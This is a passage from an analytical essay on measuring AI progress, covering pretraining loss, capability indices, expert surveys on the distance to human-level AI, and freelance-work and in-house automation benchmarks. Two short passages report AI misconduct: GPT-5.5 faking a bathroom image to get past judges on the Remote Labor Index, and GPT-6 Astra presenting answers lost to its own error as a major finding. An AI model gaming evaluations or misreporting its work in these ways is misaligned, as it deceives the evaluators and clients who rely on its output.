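Points on the index are a less natural unit than hours. The zero is arbitrary, and a ten-point gain means the same at 130 as at 160 only because the formula defines it that way. On any given test, ten points always change the logarithm of the odds by the same amount. Epoch could have chosen a formula that stretched the top of the scale, which would have made the record curve upwards while keeping the models in the same order.

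### Pretraining loss

The third measure doesn't require tasks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies share the loss of their base models, meaning models that have learned to predict text but haven't yet had reinforcement learning. He published OpenAI's own record as a first step. He gives the figures as log-perplexity, which is another name for loss. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a loss of 0.91 corresponds to about the same uncertainty as a choice between 2.5 equally likely tokens.

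OpenAI measures its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

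Standard scaling laws predict that loss will fall more slowly over time. The corrected Chinchilla formula implies that five times the compute removes about a quarter of the reducible loss. If compute grows fivefold a year, each year's drop in loss should therefore be about a quarter smaller than the last.

The slow years are as surprising as the fast one. The floor for OpenAI's code sample must be below 0.76, because a model has reached that. If OpenAI had increased the compute used to train its base models fivefold each year after GPT-4, the formula implies that the loss would have fallen by an average of at least 0.029 a year over three years, or 0.06 a year if the floor is 0.6. It actually fell by 0.022 a year. The formula describes ordinary text, so it may not fit code exactly. OpenAI apparently put much less of its growing compute into larger base models than the industry trend suggests,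 or got less improvement from it.

The LessWrong user gw (2026) makes this the main explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together at once. OpenAI could then apply all of that research in quick succession, on computers it had already acquired. gw presents this as the explanation that others have to beat, without claiming that it is certainly right. If it is right, the steep fall mostly reflects OpenAI catching up and should become gentler once it has.

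The measurement also has problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, warns that the graph may not correct for GPT-4o's change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could hide real progress in 2024. Ord suspected that OpenAI's measurement method might explain the whole shape of the graph. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small.

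Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was nearly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies measure loss on different data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

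### Why the index shows no such break

METR found no break in Epoch's index, or in a similar index of its own, that would match a sevenfold speedup in base model improvement in 2026. One might expect such a speedup to make test scores jump too.

Loss leaves out a lot of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning and illustrates this with OpenAI's models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures, based on Anthropic's version of the index.

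| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The models in the first three rows have almost the same loss, but their scores span 22 points, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but the second-lowest score. Mowshowitz draws the same lesson from a longer period. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, OpenAI's loss barely changed while its score on Epoch's index rose from 126 to 153, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time came after pretraining. People who said during those years that pretraining had stalled had a point about OpenAI, but any who concluded that AI had stalled were wrong.

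METR researchers offered a possible explanation on 5 December, in a note that METR says it reviewed less thoroughly than its reports. Test scores depend on both the quality of the base model and how much a model gains from writing more tokens before it answers, and OpenAI's models have relied on the two in different proportions over time. If longer reasoning supplied most of the gains in 2025 and better base models supplied most of them in 2026, the index could keep climbing at the same rate while the loss departed sharply from its earlier trend.

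Loss can miss much of the progress in open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well. Their index scores still rose about half as fast as the best score among all open-weight models (95% interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov wasn't sure that the result would hold for the leading companies' private models.

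Loss is still the best-defined of the three units because it is calculated directly from the probabilities a model assigns. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. At the 2026 rate, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over five months. But according to Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

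### Faster-growing inputs

Even where progress has clearly sped up, developers may just have been increasing their inputs faster. Suppose the index rises by a fixed number of points per doubling of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, or about 2.3 doublings, a rise of 6 points a year is 2.6 points per doubling. At the same return, a rise of 14 points a year requires 5.4 doublings, or about 43-fold growth in compute. The graph of scores would bend sharply upwards even though each doubling still added 2.6 points.

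Total training compute never grew that fast, but some parts of it did. Epoch AI notes that developers expanded reinforcement learning and longer reasoning within the same few months of 2024. Reinforcement learning started from a small base, and OpenAI said it used about ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, which came out four months earlier. Growth like that can't last, because once reinforcement learning takes up most of a training budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget.

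The computing power used for each answer raises a similar question about time horizons. If models finish longer tasks only because developers let them spend far more on each attempt, the trend will end when an attempt costs more than hiring a person. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that most of the progress probably has other causes. One check is to compare how quickly the cost per task and the time horizon double. If the cost doubles more slowly, each hour of human work that the AI replaces is getting cheaper.

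The comparison would be easy for loss if OpenAI released the data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the company's graph as evidence against a plateau, but wished it were plotted against training operations instead of dates. If the points on that graph lay on one smooth curve, extra compute would explain the break in 2026. A sudden drop below the curve would mean that OpenAI had found better methods or data.

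Anthropic has disclosed a little more about its training compute. According to Faisal, most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that led the field, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The year's largest runs used about 3 × 10^26. Record-sized training runs therefore don't explain Anthropic's progress.

Better methods cost money to develop, though. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's published methods and each year's public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given test result by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, that is a factor of about 44 in six years, or nearly a doubling of efficiency every year. Their largest runs used only 10^19 operations, and some methods help more at larger scales. Someone has to collect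 and filter the better data, and the compute figure for a final training run leaves out the experiments that led to it. A higher return to training compute may therefore be an ordinary return to a larger research budget.

### Breaks that survive a change of scale

A gradual acceleration can disappear when someone changes the scale, but a sudden one can't. Let x be any of these measures, and let y = g(x) be the same measure on another scale, where g is smooth and increasing. Then

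dy/dt = g′(x) × dx/dt.

The value of x is the same just before and just after a break, so g′(x) cancels when we divide the new rate by the old one. A jump from 6 to 14 points a year is therefore a 2.3-fold speed-up on every such scale. This is only approximately true of real records, which contain a few models released months apart, but sharp breaks are still much better evidence of acceleration than upward curves.

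The speed-up of 2024 passes this test and appears in three of Epoch's four measures. The kink that Nguyen and Fithian found at 30 minutes can't explain it in METR's data either. The leading models had horizons of around half an hour in late 2024, and each doubling beyond that point takes more ability, so the kink would slow the growth of horizons. So AI did start to improve faster in 2024. But companies were starting to spend heavily on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at the same time, so this is poor evidence that each unit of computing began to produce more improvement. WeirdML showed no speed-up, which also fits the view that models improved most where developers concentrated their training.

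The break in OpenAI's loss also passes the test of scale, but nobody outside the company can yet apply the test of inputs. The record covers only one company, and gw's explanation fits the slow years before the break at least as well as it fits the fast year.

Anthropic provides the best evidence for a higher return to training compute. By METR's estimate, its pace of progress roughly doubled without unusually large training runs, and METR attributes most of the change to AI's help with research. The blogger nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), which includes posts into late 2026. Split by company, Epoch's index shows that OpenAI's pace of progress about doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's rose by a similar factor in late 2025, so each company sped up once, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's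 speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough to help much. The blogger therefore asks whether Anthropic's speed-up was also an effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, a year after OpenAI's.

If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress should continue in 2027 at its new, faster rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024, instead of speeding up again.

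## How far AI has come towards human-level ability

The remaining distance is harder to measure than the pace of progress. Researchers have tried to state it as a percentage, first by asking experts and more recently by testing AI systems. The answer depends heavily on the method. In November 2026, for example, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 0%, 41% and 82% on three measures of real work.

### Hanson's straight line

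The economist Robin Hanson was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. In *AI Progress Estimate*, written after a 2012 conference on probability in AI, he guessed that the field had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human ability in the previous twenty years, at least in the areas he knew best, with no acceleration that he could see. The most impressive program at the conference, in his view, described short videos in words, and judges found 27% of its sentences true. A few other veterans there roughly agreed with his estimate.

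If a field covers a fraction f of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years, the rest will take 20/f − 20 years at the same rate. An answer of 10% therefore implies 180 more years, and 5% implies 380. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was at least a century away, and maybe many centuries.

Over the next five years, he put the same question to experts he met at talks and workshops. He asked about each field as it was understood twenty years earlier, because people looking back can redefine a field to fit whatever went well. The table lists six answers from AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, with the date each implies for human-level ability if progress continues at a constant rate.

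| Expert | Field | Year asked | Distance covered in 20 years | Human level on a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claire Cardie | Natural language | 2013 | 20% | 2093 |
| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | 2192 |
| Henry Kautz | Language | 2016 | 10% | 2196 |
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | 2392 |
| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | 2014 | under 1% | after 3990 |
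| Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | 2017 | under 0.5% | after 5990 |

Kautz and another expert, Boi Faltings, said that programs for constraint satisfaction had already reached human level or better twenty years earlier. These programs find values that meet a set of conditions, as in timetabling.

*Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, by AI Impacts, extrapolates from all of Hanson's answers and gets a median of 372 years from 2020. AI Impacts had also asked machine-learning researchers a similar question in 2016, and their 107 usable answers gave a median of 36 years, or 2056. In that survey, 67% of respondents said that progress in their field had been faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first.

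Much of the gap between the two surveys comes from differences in respondents' experience. Hanson asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. The 2016 respondents with that much experience gave a median of 142 years, while those with less than ten gave 24. Accelerating progress would produce this pattern. Suppose a field's ability doubles every five years and is now a twentieth of human level, which it will reach in about 22 years. A researcher who joined five years ago has seen the field cover 2.6% of the distance that remained when they joined, and extrapolating in a straight line gives 190 more years. For one who joined twenty years ago, the field has covered 4.7%, which gives 405. Both estimates are far too long, and the more experienced researcher's is further off. But only eight of the 2016 respondents had twenty years' experience, and AI Impacts noted that newcomers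 might overrate the progress they have seen.

### An absurd amount of computing

Critics replied in 2021 that extrapolating in a straight line leads to an absurd conclusion. Progress "at the current rate" had come from fast-growing inputs. The computing available to AI researchers had grown roughly a thousandfold in the two decades before Hanson's estimate, so the same progress for another 372 years would mean that computing kept growing at that rate the whole time.

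The critics estimated how much computing that would be. The price of an operation had been falling tenfold every 7.7 years, which over 372 years makes computing 10^48 times cheaper. World output had been growing by 3.5% a year, which would let developers spend about 10^5 times as much. Together, these trends would let a single training run use 10^53 times as much computing. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations, so the run that produced human-level AI would take 10^76. The most demanding of Cotra's targets, the computation of all animal brains since the first neurons, was 10^41 operations. Physics also sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, and at room temperature all the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth would supply enough for only about 10^55 erasures.

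A factor of 10^53 is 176 more doublings, or nearly three chessboards. The straight line is reasonable if each doubling of computing adds a fixed step of ability, as it did in chess. If that relation holds and the 5% is right, human-level AI lies about 200 doublings from where the field stood in 1992, since the first ten doublings covered a twentieth of the distance.

The critics rejected the 5% figure. They thought experts judge progress by visible results, which come late, so the last 90% of the distance might take much less than nine times as long as the first 10%. They argued that most people would place an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities well short of 90% of the way to human level, even though more than 99% of evolution's time had passed before chimpanzees appeared.

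Hanson could defend his forecast in two ways. First, he could argue that computing may not have been the obstacle. If nobody in 2012 could have built human-level AI even with unlimited computers, the amount of computing in 2392 has little to do with the forecast. But this fits poorly with his view that better hardware drives much of the progress in algorithms by letting researchers try more ideas. Second, he could accept the huge computing requirement. He has measured the remaining distance in economic growth as well as years, equating three centuries with about twenty doublings of the world economy, and he expected AI much sooner if the economy started doubling faster.

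For language, extrapolating in a straight line gave dates that were too late. Cardie's answer implied human-level language in 2093 and Kautz's in 2196, but *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) gave GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing, measured against a well-educated adult. Kautz was right, however, when he told Hanson that language research had sped up noticeably in the previous five years. Dollar's answer about grasping is harder to check. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 64.9% for the model on a simulated robotics test, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1, but a simulation leaves out much of what makes handling real objects difficult.

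The 2016 survey has held up better, although 2056 is still thirty years off. Its median looks closer when measured in computing. By the critics' method, 36 more years would have multiplied the largest training run by about 160,000, to roughly 2 × 10^28 operations. Developers have spent so much more than the trend implied that they could reach that level around 2029 if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year. This estimate assumes that computing is what matters. It also leaves out the surge in spending that respondents had already seen by 2016, and including it would raise the figure.

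### Ten abilities at ten per cent each

Hendrycks and colleagues used tests instead of the experts' impressions. One of the colleagues was Brynjolfsson, who had used the chessboard to explain automation in 2011. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human intelligence behind most modern IQ tests. They left out physical skills and scored AI out of 100, with up to ten points for each of the ten remaining abilities.

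| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The columns add up correctly. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives GPT-5 a score of 58%, but the difference is too small to matter. Official scores for newer models don't seem to exist. In November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still relied on the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues had published a year earlier.

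Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. The ability that includes reacting quickly and moving a mouse pointer therefore counts as much as all of mathematics. A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain over GPT-4 came from vision and hearing, because the version of GPT-4 they scored could not process images or audio.

A straight line through the two totals reaches 100 in early 2029. But 23 of GPT-5's 43 missing points are for speed and for storing and retrieving long-term memories, and none of those three scores rose between the two models. Extending the line means assuming that developers will fix these weaknesses as quickly as they fixed others. They might do it faster, since a single good method for letting a model keep learning after training could add most of the ten points for storage at once. But they might not find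 such a method for years.

### Paid freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures whether AI can do jobs that clients have paid for. Its 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork, include architectural plans, animations, sound editing and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

An AI receives the client's brief and files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote. Pairs of evaluators agreed 94% of the time.

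In October 2025, the best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six. Many of the failures were crude, such as an eight-second video in place of an eight-minute one. Claude Fable 5 raised the record to 15.8% in June 2026, and Anthropic reports 41.3%, or 99 projects, for Fable 5.2 in November.

The testing conditions became more generous. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports a spending limit of $30 per project in the original tests. By mid-2026 the limit was $50, and $150 for Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Each model could also work for up to 24 hours with more than 30 professional programs, while a second AI criticised its drafts. The rise to 15.8% therefore reflects better models, better tools and more money per attempt.

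The strictness of the judges matters at least as much. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about older models' work. It was far too lenient on newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when human judges passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model and seeing how crude it was.

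### Three forecasts from two scores

Anyone who wants to extend the trend from 2.5% to 41.3% has to decide what stays constant.

- **The doubling time.** The score grew 16.5-fold in 13 months, which is about four doublings, or one every 3.2 months. Only 1.3 doublings remain before 100%.
- **The monthly change in log-odds.** The log-odds of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)), the quantity METR uses to fit its time horizons. They rose from −3.66 to −0.35, or 0.255 a month. A score of 95% has log-odds of 2.94. (The log-odds of 100% are infinite, so this method never gets there.)
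- **The number of points gained each month.** The score rose by 38.8 points, or about 3 a month, and 58.7 points remain.

| What stays constant | Milestone | Months after November 2026 | Months, if the latest score were 21.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 100% | 4 | 9 |
| Monthly change in log-odds | 95% | 13 | 23 |
| Points gained per month | 100% | 20 | 54 |

The last column replaces Fable 5.2 with Claude Opus 5.5, which has the next-highest score in Anthropic's table. Using Fable 5.2 instead more than halves two of the three forecasts and nearly halves the other.

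The two scores also lead to three different estimates of how much of the journey since October 2025 is over: 76% if the doubling time is constant, 50% measured in log-odds and 40% measured in percentage points. Each score is only the percentage of successes on a particular set of projects, so it doesn't show whether the next ten points will be as hard to gain as the last ten.

Fable 5's score of 15.8% in June, eight months after the start, provides a rough check. For that date, the straight line through the two end points gives 26%, the log-odds method gives 16% and constant doubling gives 14%. The score counts against the straight line but can't distinguish between the other two methods, because p / (1 − p) is almost equal to p when the score p is small. As with the hidden ceiling, the two methods diverge only at high scores.

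An automation rate of 100% may be the wrong target. Mazeika and colleagues also rank AI systems on an Elo scale, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000, and they treat the automation rate as the chance that an AI at least equals the professional. If two professionals were equally good and judges always picked a winner, each would win half the time. On that reading, AI reaches human level at about 50%, which is less than three months away by all three methods. Ties count as successes, so the figure for equals would be somewhat above 50%. Having a second group of freelancers redo the same projects would provide a measurement of it.

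Even a perfect score on the index would leave a lot of work untested, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that need a team or conversations with the client. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), by two Epoch AI researchers, argues that progress on the index should go along with real usefulness, but that its projects are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole professions.

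### Epoch's own jobs

Epoch AI then tested six models on work from its own office, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the criteria it applies to employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if a person had handed it in.

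Some of the mistakes were errors of judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it allowed other models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a major finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 studied many examples of Epoch's house style and still produced a cluttered chart.

Epoch repeated the tests in November with newer models. According to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of test scores.

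A model can average 82% and still have a pass rate of zero if a task needs everything to be right, because failures compound as they do over the steps of a long task. With 20 independent requirements, a model that meets each one 82% of the time completes the whole task about 2% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it completes the task 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. The pass rate would therefore stay near zero for a long time and then rise steeply, as the chessboard argument predicts. But requirements aren't equally hard, and Hong and colleagues warn that the 65% may consist mostly of the easier ones. In that case, the remaining 35% could take much longer than this calculation suggests.

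The pass rate of zero also depends on which tasks stay in the test. Epoch removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task once AI can do it, the pass rate will stay near zero however much AI improves. Hanson's rule of judging a field as people defined it twenty years earlier helps prevent both this mistake and the opposite one.

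### Famous proofs and cluttered charts

In the same autumn, AI produced mathematics that no person had managed. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of approximate calculation. In November, mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

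None of this would add a point to Hendrycks and colleagues' score. Their mathematics tests run from arithmetic to calculus, and GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics. Their scale measures how well an AI covers the abilities of an educated adult, so going beyond them earns no extra points.

How close a model appears to be to human-level ability depends on which abilities are counted. GPT-5 scores 36 out of 40 points (90%) on general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, but 11 out of 40 (28%) on vision, speed and the two kinds of long-term memory. GPT-4 scores 45% and 18% on the same groups. Over the two and a half years between the models, people whose work depends on the first group saw much more progress than those whose work depends on the second.

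In a simple average, strength in one ability compensates for weakness in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objected that a system scoring 90% on speed and zero on storing memories still gets nine points towards its total, although it is doubtful whether a system that can't retain new information is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues made much the same point and recommended publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

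Multiplying the scores instead of adding them overcorrects. The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product, so GPT-5's zero for storage makes its mean zero. If it earned a single point for storage, its simple average would rise from 57% to 58%, but its geometric mean would jump from 0% to 49%. An observer using that measure would see no progress for years, and then one small improvement would appear to cover nearly half the distance.

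Which average is better depends on how people use the AI. If people can split up a job, they can give AI the parts it does well and do the rest themselves, so its strengths are useful immediately. If AI has to do the whole job alone, its weakest necessary ability limits how well it can do the job. Developers can sometimes hide a weakness. For example, they make up for poor long-term memory by letting a model read a lot of text at once. This works for a few hours of material but, Hendrycks and colleagues argue, not for weeks of accumulated experience.

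Because models' abilities are uneven, the Remote Labor Index also can't be converted into a time horizon. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on projects that had taken professionals longer. They failed at some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music, but needed only a few minutes for some coding and digital art that takes a person hours.

Informed people therefore disagree about whether human-level AI already exists. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Brockman said that AGI was here, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. Mowshowitz reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI".

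### How wide the human range is

Each of these percentages is measured against a single human level, but that level differs between studies. Hendrycks and colleagues used a well-educated adult, Mazeika and colleagues used a specialist freelancer, and Epoch used its own staff. In Epoch's November tests, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre but fell short of an employee.

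Yudkowsky has argued that the gap in intelligence between an average person and Einstein is trivial compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee, whether measured by the number of neurons or the amount of evolution involved. People tend to imagine the four as roughly evenly spaced. On his view, an AI that needed ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might get from average person to Einstein in a day. If he is right, AI will look clearly subhuman until just before it becomes superhuman.

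Scott Alexander at first found Yudkowsky's argument convincing and cited Go in its support. In 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old after receiving an 11-stone head start. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's greatest players, by four games to one. But Katja Grace of AI Impacts collected data on many skills and found that computers usually took decades to go from mediocre to outstanding by human standards. Go programs, too, had improved fairly gradually before AlphaGo. In Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Alexander tried to reconcile her data with Yudkowsky's argument and considered four explanations.

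1. Grace suggested that harmful mutations make some people much worse at a task than others. Breaking a random part makes a machine worse, but that says little about how hard the machine was to design.
2. Human brains may be badly suited to chess, so that people have to play it in a roundabout way and differ greatly in how well they manage. Driving counts against this. It uses skills that brains are built for, and in 2017 self-driving cars still seemed stuck between the worst and the best human drivers.
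3. AI may be superhuman at some parts of a task and subhuman at others, and average out somewhere in the human range. Alexander accepted that this happens, but was surprised that the average landed there so often.
4. Humans may be so far ahead of other animals that even the differences among them are large. In one sample of 46 men, brain volume ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread nearly as wide as the gap between the smallest of those brains and a large chimpanzee's.

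Alexander thought the fourth explanation fitted the data best, though he found it hard to believe. It would mean that AI needs a long time to cross the human range. It would also mean that evolution increased intelligence enormously in a short time, so adding more resources to a good design might make it far more intelligent.

Chess gives an idea of how many doublings of computing power separate weak human players from the best. A weak casual player has a rating of perhaps 1,000, and Kasparov's was just under 2,800. At the 37.6 points a year that Thompson and colleagues measured, programs need about 48 years to cover that range. At 73 points per doubling, they need about 25 doublings, equivalent to more than a third of the squares on a chessboard.

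AI crossed the range of human ability in mathematics in a small fraction of the time it took in chess. GPT-4, released in March 2023, earned four of ten points on the mathematics tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, and none for geometry or calculus. About three and a half years later, AI was proving conjectures that the best mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. That is still far longer than Yudkowsky's single day.

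The crossings of the human range in chess and mathematics look more alike when measured in doublings of compute. Effective compute has grown by something like 15-fold to 50-fold a year, or about 14 to 20 doublings in three and a half years. The comparison is rough, because the chess figure counts only hardware and estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. But it suggests that the human range in mathematics also spans many doublings, and that AI crossed it quickly mainly because effective compute now doubles every few months.
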